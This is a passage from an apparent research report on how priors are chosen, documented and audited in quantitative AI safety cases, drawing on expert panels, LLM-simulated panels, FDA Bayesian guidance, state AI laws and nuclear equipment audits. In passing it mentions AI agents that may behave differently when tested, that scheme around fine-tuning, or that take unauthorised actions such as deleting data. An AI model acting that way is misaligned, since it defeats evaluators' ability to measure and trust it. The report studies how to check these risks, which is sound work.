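Suppose one expert puts a failure probability at 0.01 and another at 0.00001. Their arithmetic mean is about 0.005. Their geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about 0.0003, roughly a sixteenth as large. If the limit is 0.001, the system fails under the arithmetic mean but passes under the geometric mean, so "the average of our experts" is ambiguous unless the safety case specifies which mean it uses.

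The arithmetic mean of two experts' estimates is appropriate if one expert is correct and nobody knows which. It also lets the more pessimistic expert largely determine the result. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same quantity with multiplicative errors. For a safety case, the arithmetic mean is usually the safer default, because with the geometric mean one extremely confident expert can lower the estimate by orders of magnitude.

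It is better still to keep both experts' views in the calculation. If the failure probability were 0.01, as the pessimist estimates, the chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row would be about 0.00004. Passing them all would therefore all but rule out that estimate. If the prior gave each expert a weight of one half, the expected failure probability would fall from 0.005 to about 0.00001. An organiser who had recorded only the average of 0.005 could not do this calculation.

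The last step is to record the individual estimates and the reasons for them. In the SaferAI pilot, Murray and colleagues printed every expert's anonymised estimates before and after discussion. For example, one expert first estimated 75% on the easiest question, where the starting figure was 25%, and lowered this to 30% after discussion.

### Three ways to run a panel

In the Sheffield method, each expert first makes a private judgement. A facilitator then reveals the judgements, and the group tries to agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the experts discuss them. This removes the need for a pooling formula, but a persuasive speaker can have a lot of influence. The method doesn't require experts to answer questions with known answers, so a reviewer may have no direct measure of the group's calibration.

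*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that in Cooke's classical model, the organisers include calibration questions whose answers they already know or will learn during the study. Experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

The score for statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Over 20 questions, they would expect one true value below their 5th percentile and one above their 95th. Three below and three above, with the rest evenly split, gives a score of about 0.1. Six below and six above gives about one in a million. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the two together set the expert's weight. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based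 Expert Elicitation*, a study of foodborne disease, a factor of two in this second score is a very noticeable difference. Accuracy therefore affects the weight much more, and an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving narrow ranges.

Cooke's model has the most direct evidence behind it. Eggstaff and colleagues took 62 elicitation studies, used some of the calibration questions to weight the experts, and tested those weights on the rest. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, written by users of the method, presents the results as support for weighting experts by performance rather than equally.

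For AI, it is hard to find calibration questions close enough to the real one. Organisers could ask experts to predict benchmark results that will be published a month later, and the field moves fast enough to provide many such questions. But an expert who predicts benchmark scores well may be bad at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their numbers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers over repeated rounds. Three rounds usually take three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Its discussion step is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and the organisers then combine the estimates mathematically if experts still disagree. Murray and colleagues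 cite earlier research in which this discussion made answers more accurate. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since people may converge on a wrong one.

### Borrowing from similar systems

Past cases can supply a prior without an expert panel, but someone still has to judge how similar they are to the case being assessed. One nuclear plant owners' group scaled up data from equipment already in service. Finding a starting point is harder for an AI catastrophe, because people disagree about which past cases are comparable at all.

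A power prior discounts old data by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. If the predecessor failed 3 times in 1,000 tests and the discount is 0.1, the old data contributes

p^0.3 × (1−p)^99.7

which is what 0.3 failures in 100 tests would contribute. Combined with a Jeffreys prior, this gives Beta(0.8, 100.2).

Discounting old data can make an estimate less cautious. Suppose the new version then passes 1,000 tests. Counting the old data in full gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0017, discounting it to a tenth gives 0.0007, and ignoring it gives 0.0005. A heavier discount helps the developer here because it gives less weight to the predecessor's failures, but it hurt the developer in the earlier example with a clean predecessor. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer chose the discount before seeing the old results.

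A mixture prior is a weighted average of an informative prior and a vague one. In the earlier dispute, the developer who started from Beta(1, 9999) and the reviewer who started from the uniform prior might agree to give each prior a weight of one half.

| Prior | Mean after 0 failures in 1,000 | Mean after 5 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's, Beta(1, 9999) | 0.00009 | 0.0005 |
| Reviewer's, Beta(1, 1) | 0.001 | 0.006 |
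| Half of each | 0.00009 | 0.006 |

The mixture works well when the tests go badly. Five failures would be very unlikely under the developer's prior, so its weight drops from 50% to 0.6% and the estimate ends up close to the observed rate. When the tests go well, the mixture gives almost exactly the developer's answer, even though it was meant as a compromise. The uniform prior gives substantial probability to high failure rates, so a run with no failures cuts its weight to 0.1%.

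Discounting the old version's 10,000 tests to a tenth with a power prior gave 0.0005. With a limit of 1 in 5,000 (0.0002), the system therefore passes if the parties compromise by using a mixture and fails if they use a power prior. Both methods are valid. A mixture gives a probability that the old data is relevant and updates it with the new tests, while a power prior fixes in advance how much each old test counts. If an AI model may recognise tests, a run of new tests without failures is a weak reason to restore full trust in the old data.

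### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The SaferAI pilot comes closest to a direct test of whether two teams would reach the same prior. Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups and gave both the same material and procedure. The experts started from a 25% chance that the criminals would succeed without a language model, then revised this figure for models able to solve increasingly hard tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles.

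The groups nearly agreed on the easiest of the five tasks. For the fourth, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the other group's two estimates were both 33%. Members of the higher group reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The lower group thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of real malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculate an average gap of 16.6 percentage points between the groups across the five tasks.

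The size of the gap between the groups is uncertain, because the workshop lasted two hours and only seven experts answered every question. Still, discussion brought the experts' answers closer together within each group but left the groups far apart. A developer who had convened only one group would have seen good agreement and no sign of the disagreement between groups.

In December 2025, SaferAI expanded the pilot into a full method, published as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They calculate the expected yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They estimate each factor first for attacks without AI, mostly from historical rates and incident reports, and then for attacks using AI models of increasing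 ability.

A Bayesian network links the estimates in a diagram where each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities feeding into it, such as the hardest benchmark task the AI model can solve. A computer repeatedly draws one value for every quantity and calculates the damage, which gives a distribution for total damage. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, chosen at random with equal probability. The result is an equal-weight mixture of the experts' distributions, and its mean is the arithmetic average of their means.

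The historical part looks easier to reproduce than the rest. As a check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons supporting them, before sending all twelve to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three altered probabilities. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and a few probabilities.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, ransomware against small businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. To cover all nine kinds of attack, the researchers used five simulated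 experts, each an instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with a different professional background.

For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. In some comparisons, the estimated increase in total risk from AI was more than ten times as large with the human experts as with the simulated ones.

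The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges. In the espionage model, access to the best AI of the time appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this odd result partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetric distributions. As in the lognormal example, cutting the upper tail lowers the mean even if the central estimate doesn't change.

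A second team would probably not get the same numbers, and SaferAI doesn't claim otherwise. Its researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and say they published them so that experts can find where they disagree. That is harder to do with a phrase like "very low".

### Panels made entirely of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried to make elicitation reproducible by replacing the human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the instances 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The instances gave probabilities, received a summary of the group's answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

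The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters on these questions, largely because it avoided extreme probabilities. Avoiding them is a drawback in a safety case, where the relevant prior may be 1 in 10,000. A hundred yes-or-no questions can't show whether anyone is calibrated at that level.

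The panel then assessed eight doubts about the example safety case on cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. The standard deviations were only 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues take this as a sign of consistency, but the small spread is partly a result of the procedure, which pushes the instances towards agreement and stops when they reach it. The final average also gives more weight to instances whose answers changed little between rounds, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose answers are accurate.

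A second team that ran the same program on the same model would probably get similar numbers. A team with a different model might not. Lorenz and Fritz measured this on SaferAI's ransomware questions, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, so this is not a fully independent check.)

| Comparison | Average difference in first round | After sharing feedback |
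|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Feedback almost eliminated the differences within a simulated panel but barely changed those between models. A developer who reports only the spread within one panel would therefore understate the uncertainty. Running the panel on several models is an easy way to reveal more of it, but may still miss errors the models share. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets, both models gave a median sea-level contribution by 2050 under high warming of about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

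Simulated panels did much better on questions with checkable answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other scores. For the same two models, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Most of the panel's skill came from knowing which agent it was predicting, and on two of the three benchmarks its predictions were useless without the names. Across the benchmarks, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

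Repeating the exercise also takes little time. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer ice-sheet observations to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A developer could use the same approach to show which piece of evidence a prior depends on, something few human panels have time to do.

### Priors for separate components

*CENTRY*, the scheme for monitoring a running AI system, sets its priors from properties of the system's parts. For a dataset, these properties include where the data came from, how well it represents the population and how easily someone could have poisoned it. For hardware, they include memory and computing power, and for the model, robustness and interpretability. The paper likens the prior for a dataset to a film rating, which a board assigns based on the film's content before any audience sees it.

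CENTRY leaves open how to construct the prior and allows the method to vary between fields, whereas a film board has categories and precedents. For datasets, it requires only that the prior reflect their relative expected risk. Two teams that agree on every property of three datasets and rank them identically could both meet this requirement even if one assigned risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10% and the other assigned 10%, 20% and 30%. Observations of the running system may bring the teams' estimates closer, but the decision to deploy comes before those observations exist. To get the same prior from both teams, CENTRY's users would need a published rule for turning the listed properties into a distribution.

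## What should a developer have to write down about a prior, and who can require it?

Two teams can't compare their priors unless each writes down how it arrived at its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs for sale, gives a very detailed list of what to write in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft covers trials that use Bayesian methods for their main result.

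FDA asked for comments on the draft by 13 March 2026 and had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because FDA uses "should" only for recommendations, but a company that needs FDA's approval has an obvious reason to follow them. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft as both permitting Bayesian methods and recommending that companies justify their priors, work out in advance how the trial is likely to perform, and make their computations open enough for a regulator to review.

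### What FDA asks for

FDA is most demanding about "borrowing", which means building a prior from earlier data. One precedent is Rebyota, a treatment for a recurrent gut infection that FDA approved in 2022. The main analysis of its final trial borrowed data from an earlier trial of the same product. Supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs borrowed from adult trials to assess the effect in children. FDA's reviewers accepted this because the disease works in a similar way in both groups, although it progresses differently. A new version of an AI model is closer to the diabetes case, because it differs in a relevant way from the version that produced the earlier data.

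A company that wants to borrow should document:

- the full prior, with its parameters and assumptions, and any prior that it implies for other quantities
- every source it used, every source it excluded, and why
- evidence that points the other way, and the steps it took to avoid picking favourable studies
- how far it discounts the old data, and the reason for that amount
- how much influence the prior has, for example as an effective sample size
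- what the analysis will do if the new data conflict with the prior
- the alternative priors it will try

The final report should give the results under those alternatives, along with the code, the software versions and the seeds for any random sampling.

Implied or "induced" priors are easy to overlook. The Jeffreys prior for a failure probability implies, before any testing, a 98% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 tasks. Few developers who choose it as a neutral starting point would agree with that prediction.

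When the discount depends on the new data, the effective sample size changes with the results. The half-and-half mixture in the earlier dispute between a developer and a reviewer had an effective sample size of about 10,000 tests after a run with no failures and almost zero after five failures. FDA therefore recommends reporting the effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes, including its mean and maximum, and recalculating it after the trial.

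FDA also warns that a prior can determine the conclusion by itself. If a company used adult results without discounting them, those results would already meet the usual criteria for success and would often outweigh the results of the trial in children. The developer's Beta(1, 9999) prior had the same problem, because its mean was below the limit of 1 in 5,000 before anyone had tested the new version.

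The FDA generally wants records of individual patients so that reviewers can check whether the earlier patients resemble the new ones. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be transcripts of individual tasks. A total such as "four failures in 20,000 tasks" doesn't show what the agent was doing, what permissions it had or how anyone would have noticed a failure.

*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, 2026) responded to FDA's move with stricter advice. Oke wants companies to justify informative priors from published data instead of individual experts' opinions, whereas FDA includes expert opinion among the possible sources. Oke also wants companies to include a reference analysis without informative priors, and suggests translating a prior into equivalent data so that readers can question the source of those data as they would question the study itself.

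Oke's advice works well for an AI agent's routine errors, which leave records. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no suitable data, so a developer who wants an informative prior may have to rely on judgement. The reference analysis is then even more useful, because it shows how much of the conclusion comes from that judgement.

### Noninformative, sceptical and informative priors

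The justification FDA asks for depends on the kind of prior. Informative priors that borrow outside data need the most. Noninformative priors use no outside information, and FDA doesn't prefer any one way of constructing them. It notes that they usually have little effect but can matter a lot when the data contain little information about a quantity, as with rare failures. A "minimally informative" prior uses only general knowledge, such as how large an effect could plausibly be.

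Sceptical priors make it harder to conclude that a drug has a large benefit. The FDA considers them reasonable when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be much better than an existing one. Sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development. In a safety case, a sceptical prior would favour failure rates above the limit, so the test evidence would have to be strong enough to outweigh it.

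The label "sceptical" is not enough, though, because a prior with that label can be more lenient than the uniform prior. Suppose the limit is 1 failure per 1,000 tasks and a developer offers Beta(1, 499) as a sceptical prior because its mean is twice the limit. After 3,000 clean tasks, this prior gives a 97% probability that the rate is below the limit, while the uniform prior gives 95%. Beta(1, 499) gives the higher figure because it is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 498 extra clean tasks. Beta(2, 998) has the same mean but gives only 91%. A reviewer should therefore check how a sceptical prior affects the result.

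### Why the prior has to come first

The FDA wants companies to fix the prior in the trial protocol before the trial starts. Otherwise the trial's results could count twice, and a developer who has seen them could choose a prior that produces the desired answer.

An invented example shows how easy this is. A developer has monitored 20,000 tasks by an older agent and found four serious unauthorised actions. It tests a new agent on 3,000 tasks and wants to be 95% sure that the new agent's rate of such actions is below 1 per 1,000 tasks. The new agent takes one such action in the test. If the developer starts from the Jeffreys prior and ignores the old data, it can be only 89% sure. If it also counts each old task as a tenth of a new one, it can be 96.5% sure, which is enough to meet its target.

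With two failures, the claim would fail at that weight but hold if the developer raised the weight to a fifth. With three failures, it would need a weight of three tenths. Three failures in 3,000 tasks puts the observed rate exactly at the limit, yet the developer could still report almost 96% confidence that the true rate is below it. Any of the three weights would seem reasonable to a reader who saw only the final choice.

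A developer that fixes the prior before the new tests can still choose it to suit agent A's record, which it already knows. FDA notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the earlier trials' results. An AI developer can rarely do this with its own previous model. It could instead adopt one discounting rule for all future versions, or let someone who hasn't seen the record choose the discount.

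AI development has no clear starting point comparable to enrolling the first patient in a clinical trial. Developers test models throughout training, so a prior written just before the "final" tests may already reflect the results of hundreds of informal ones. The developer should therefore list the tests it had already run when it wrote the prior, and file the statement with an outside reviewer who can confirm the date.

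### A specimen statement

The statement below applies FDA's list to agents A and B. All the facts and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 95% probability that agent B takes a serious unauthorised action in fewer than 1 per 1,000 tasks |
| What counts | Deleting data, moving money or using credentials without permission, as judged by two human reviewers |
| Prior | Beta(0.9, 2000.1) for the chance of failure on one task. The mean is 0.45 per 1,000, with an 89% probability that the rate is below the limit |
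| Induced prior | 31% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 tasks |
| Source used | Agent A: 4 failures in 20,000 monitored tasks. The reviewer has the transcripts |
| Source excluded | 50,000 unmonitored tasks by agent A with no reported failures, because nobody was looking for them |
| Contrary evidence | Agent B has wider permissions. An outside team also provoked agent A into two failures with hostile instructions |
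| Discount | Each old task counts as a tenth of a new one, because permissions and the mix of tasks have changed. The remainder of the prior is the Jeffreys prior |
| Influence | The prior is worth about 2,000 tasks, against 3,000 new ones |
| Test and pass rule | 3,000 new tasks. The claim passes with no failures or one |
| Assumption about the tests | Agent B behaves in tests as it does in use. The developer has no direct evidence for this |
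| Conflict plan | If B fails six or more times, which has a 4% chance under the prior, drop the old data and report the result from the Jeffreys prior |
| Alternatives | Jeffreys prior alone; old data at full weight; sceptical prior, Beta(2, 998) |
| Code and date | Script and software version, filed with the outside reviewer before the final tests, with a list of earlier tests |

The discount is the weakest entry, because changes in permissions explain why an old task should count for less, but not why it should count for a tenth instead of a twentieth. The FDA asks for a reason for the amount, and suggests that formal expert elicitation may sometimes help. A developer with a longer history could also look at how much failure rates changed between earlier versions of its system.

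The developer can calculate the main results before running any tests. The table shows the probability that agent B's failure rate is below the limit, for different numbers of failures in the 3,000 tasks.

| Prior | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prior, old data at a tenth | 99.5% | 96.5% | 89% |
| Jeffreys prior, no old data | 99% | 89% | 69% |
| Sceptical prior | 91% | 76% | 57% |
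| Old data at full weight | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The old data therefore allow agent B one failure. At full weight, they would allow it to fail 11 times in 3,000 tasks, a rate almost four times the limit, and still pass. Someone who holds the sceptical prior would reject the claim even after a run with no failures, and would need about 3,750 failure-free tasks to accept it.

FDA also asks how a planned trial would perform if the prior were wrong. For agent B, this means calculating how often systems with different true failure rates would pass.

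| True failure rate | Passes with the main prior | Passes with the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per 1,000 | 88% | 55% |
| 1 per 1,000 (the limit) | 20% | 5% |
| 2 per 1,000 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Borrowing makes a good system much more likely to pass, but it also quadruples the chance that a system at the limit passes. Conventional drug trials usually hold an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 2.5%. Meeting that standard for agent B would take about 3,700 tasks without a failure.

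FDA doesn't always require that limit when a trial borrows data. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew beforehand, FDA allows a decision based directly on the posterior probability. It also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows, partly because borrowing assumes that the old data are relevant. FDA's position is consistent, but a safety case should still report how often an unsafe system would pass, because a reader who rejects the prior can use that figure and has little use for the posterior probability.

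Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a developer tests three successive versions, each exactly at the limit, and applies the main prior's rule each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. For trials with several decision points, FDA wants the criteria for success fixed at each one. An AI developer should likewise disclose how many earlier versions failed the same test.

### What current AI rules require

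AI developers face much looser reporting rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the state substantially rewrote the act in March to follow California's law more closely.

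California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York uses the same definition. Neither state says how probable a risk must be to count as material.

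California and New York both place the main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The duties in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) are nearly identical to California's. Neither state's duties require a numerical estimate, so a summary with a verbal rating such as "very low" could apparently comply. The duties also don't mention priors or require developers to state the assumptions and uncertainty behind a risk estimate.

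The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to developers of the most capable models who choose to sign it. They agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but may do so in words, numbers or both. They also report to the EU's AI Office, and their reports should explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. The chapter doesn't specifically require them to state a prior.

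| | EU code, July 2025 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Probability and severity, in words or numbers | Summary of the assessment and its results |
| Assumptions and uncertainty | Explanation, including how people will use the model | No specific requirement |
| Outside review | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
| Prior | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

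An earlier version of the New York law, posted on the New York State Senate site, came closer to FDA's approach. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The amended law omits that clause. The clause did not cover the prior, so repeating the tests would not have let an outsider reproduce the final probability. The final law also omits the third-party audit found in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

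New York could still ask developers for more without passing another law. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A short statement of the prior seems to fit that purpose, at least for developers who publish a numerical estimate.

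Developers can also bind themselves through their safety frameworks. Both states require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York can fine those that break theirs up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer's framework promised a statement like the specimen for every numerical risk claim, that promise would become enforceable. Both states also require frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so if a standard on priors were published, developers would at least have to explain how they handle it.

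Both states ban materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but these bans are a weaker tool. They might cover a failure rate reported without disclosing that it depends on an extreme prior, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Reasonable people can differ over a prior, so a developer would often have a plausible defence.

Published statements may also be incomplete, because developers can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some of the data behind a prior, such as records of customers' tasks, would be hard to publish. The parameters, the discount and the results under alternative priors reveal much less, so a developer would need a better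 reason to withhold them.

### Why a numerical limit rewards low estimates

If regulators required numbers, they would create another problem. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), a numerical risk threshold gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. A developer whose estimate is above the threshold can make the system safer, as intended, but it can also change the calculation to get a lower number.

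After Agent B's one failure in 3,000 tasks, the developer would need about 900 more clean tasks to support its claim if it started from the Jeffreys prior without the old data, but none if it counted the old data at a tenth of their weight. If several discounts are defensible and only some allow a release, staff who want to release the system may sincerely find those more convincing.

Weak monitoring can also make a threshold easier to meet. If agent A's developer had missed two of the four failures, agent B would have started with a more favourable prior. This error is harder to find than an optimistic discount, because the statement would look complete and the arithmetic would be correct. The FDA's request for information about data quality and excluded sources helps only if someone checks the underlying records.

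A developer that avoids numbers still has an incentive to understate risk. It can choose "very low" just as it can choose a small percentage, and outsiders will find it harder to show that the words are wrong. Current state laws may even favour vagueness, since they penalise misleading claims but don't require a numerical estimate. A rule that requires numbers should therefore also require the prior, or careful developers will face more criticism than those who say little.

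One proposal is for regulators to mandate risk models and have independent experts audit them. A mandated model would specify the steps from test results to estimated harm, so a developer couldn't drop an inconvenient one. The auditors would check the inputs, including the discount on old data and the search for earlier failures. This would leave developers less freedom than disclosure alone, but a mistake in the mandated model would affect every developer that used it. The regulator would also have to revise the model quickly as AI systems changed.

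The audit would need to be independent in practice. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful, but they depend on access that Anthropic chooses to give. The FDA has much more power because it can ask for the prior before a trial begins and refuse to approve the drug afterwards. The California and New York laws give state officials no comparable power to approve a model before release, so a developer there can publish its conclusion and deploy the model before anyone outside the company has examined the prior.

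## How does an auditor check a prior?

If a developer shows its prior to an outsider before deploying a system, the outsider has to work out which parts can be checked. Nuclear regulation offers a well-documented example. In *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data*, the statisticians Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues (2020) reviewed a set of priors for emergency equipment on behalf of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They called the work behind the priors a "very credible effort" but judged the priors themselves "deficient for use in risk assessments". They published enough numbers for a reader to repeat most of their checks, and to run one that they proposed but did not carry out.

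### How the owners' group built its priors

FLEX equipment consists of portable generators, pumps and air compressors that nuclear plants keep for disasters more severe than their design allows for. For each type, risk models need the probability that a unit fails to start and its hourly failure rate once running.

An association of reactor owners, the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, collected test records from US plants. It sorted the equipment into 16 classes, which gave 32 quantities to estimate. For 11 of them the records held fewer than 50 starts or 100 running hours. These 11 involved about 9% of the equipment, according to Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*. For these the group built what it called weakly informed priors:

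1. Take the mean and standard deviation of the failure rate for similar equipment installed permanently in plants.
2. Multiply both by 4, because portable equipment may be less reliable or harder to use.
3. Multiply the variance by a further factor if the distribution still looks too narrow.
4. Fit a beta distribution for starting or a gamma distribution for running.
5. Update on the FLEX records. If the posterior looks too narrow, return to step 3 and raise the factor.

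A gamma distribution can serve as a prior for an hourly failure rate, as a beta distribution can for a probability. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/*b* and acts like a record of *a* failures in *b* hours. After *f* failures in *t* hours, it becomes Gamma(*a*+*f*, *b*+*t*).

### Tracing the numbers to their sources

An auditor needs a prior's inputs to rebuild it. The draft from the owners' group omitted the spread of each installed-equipment distribution, the source chosen for each one, and the variance factors from step 3. The group supplied them privately when the reviewers asked, but other readers could not have reproduced the priors.

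The underlying data also raised doubts. The records for one class of pump came from two machines at a single site, and another class had no records. A few components had histories from before the FLEX programme, which were long enough to outweigh the data from newer equipment and may have been less complete. For one type of diesel pump, the group had used failure rates from installed pumps that work on a different principle.

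NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) lists several basic questions that NRC staff asked about what counted as a test. They asked whether every scheduled maintenance task involved starting a generator or some were only checklists, whether one start that satisfied both a monthly and an annual requirement counted twice, and whether the generators carried any load while running. The draft also lacked an explicit definition of failure, so two analysts could have classified the same event differently.

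These questions apply to AI. If an agent had no opportunity to take an unauthorised action during a task, the task should not count as a passed test of whether it would take one. A developer can also accidentally count the same evidence twice by reporting the same transcripts under two evaluations.

### Testing the multiplier of 4

The owners' group chose a multiplier of 4 by engineering judgement and did not describe any attempt to validate it. Gentillon and colleagues pointed out that some classes of portable equipment had plenty of records, so the group could compare their failure rates with those of installed equipment. If portable equipment fails about four times as often, the difference should appear in those classes. This check would not use the same data twice, because the group would then apply the multiplier only to poorly tested classes.

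An auditor can do this with the published figures. The table gives the ratio of the owners' group's estimate for portable equipment to the mean for installed equipment, for every class and failure type with at least six failures.

| Portable equipment | FLEX record | Installed mean | FLEX estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators, medium voltage, starting | 67 failures in 2,346 starts | 0.0029 | 0.031 | 11 |
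| Turbine generators, medium voltage, starting | 6 in 158 | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.8 |
| Diesel pumps, high pressure, starting | 8 in 223 | 0.0022 | 0.126 | 58 |
| Diesel pumps, medium pressure, starting | 24 in 1,659 | 0.0022 | 0.017 | 7.6 |
| Diesel pumps, low pressure, starting | 40 in 1,666 | 0.0022 | 0.024 | 11 |
| Diesel air compressors, starting | 6 in 293 | 0.0082 | 0.022 | 2.7 |
| Diesel generators, medium voltage, running | 12 in 4,086 hours | 0.0015 | 0.0035 | 2.3 |
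| Diesel pumps, medium pressure, running | 12 in 2,469 hours | 0.00098 | 0.0062 | 6.3 |
| Diesel pumps, low pressure, running | 9 in 1,424 hours | 0.00098 | 0.0093 | 9.5 |

The multiplier does badly. In six of the nine cases the ratio is above 4, so the adjustment that was supposed to be cautious would have been too optimistic. For the turbine generators it would have been far too pessimistic: four times the installed mean is 0.20, while the 90% interval from the FLEX records runs from 0.019 to 0.070. (The ratio of 58 owes a lot to the estimation method, which fitted a very skewed distribution across plants. The raw count gives about 17.)

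The diesel generator result also needs care because plants differ. The distribution that the owners' group fitted implies that at about a fifth of plants, portable generators fail to start at most four times as often as installed ones. But the multiplier was meant to set an industry mean, and it was too low for that by a factor of almost three.

No single replacement for 4 would fit all nine cases. Keeping the method would require a prior wide enough to cover ratios from below 1 to above 10. It would also require assuming that the poorly tested classes resemble the well-tested ones, which Gentillon and colleagues did not take for granted.

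An AI developer could run the same check on its discount for old data. If the discount would have failed for most past version changes, the developer needs a good argument for applying it to the next one.

### Tuning the prior after seeing the data

Step 5 was a more serious problem because it made the prior depend on the test results that were supposed to update it. The owners' group measured the width of a distribution by its range factor, the square root of the 95th percentile divided by the 5th. It wanted posteriors with range factors between 5 and 10, and raised the variance of the prior by trial and error to get them.

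Posteriors are supposed to narrow as evidence accumulates. An analyst who keeps widening the prior to prevent this discards part of what the tests have shown, though the change may look harmless because a wider prior seems to express more doubt. Gentillon and colleagues advised analysts who dislike a posterior to collect more data and leave the prior alone.

They also doubted that the target range was wide enough. The group had started from a single best estimate and adjusted the spread until it seemed reasonable. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that this habit tends to produce ranges that are too narrow.

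A second analyst could not have repeated the tuning, because the choice of variance factor followed no written rule. The tuning also missed its target for three of the 11 posteriors, which ended up with range factors below 4, and for some classes no variance factor could have reached the target.

An auditor can check whether a prior depends on the test results without knowing what the analyst was thinking. The auditor runs the analyst's procedure with the same background information but invented test results. If the prior changes, the procedure is using the results. This check requires a written procedure.

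### A formula error behind plausible results

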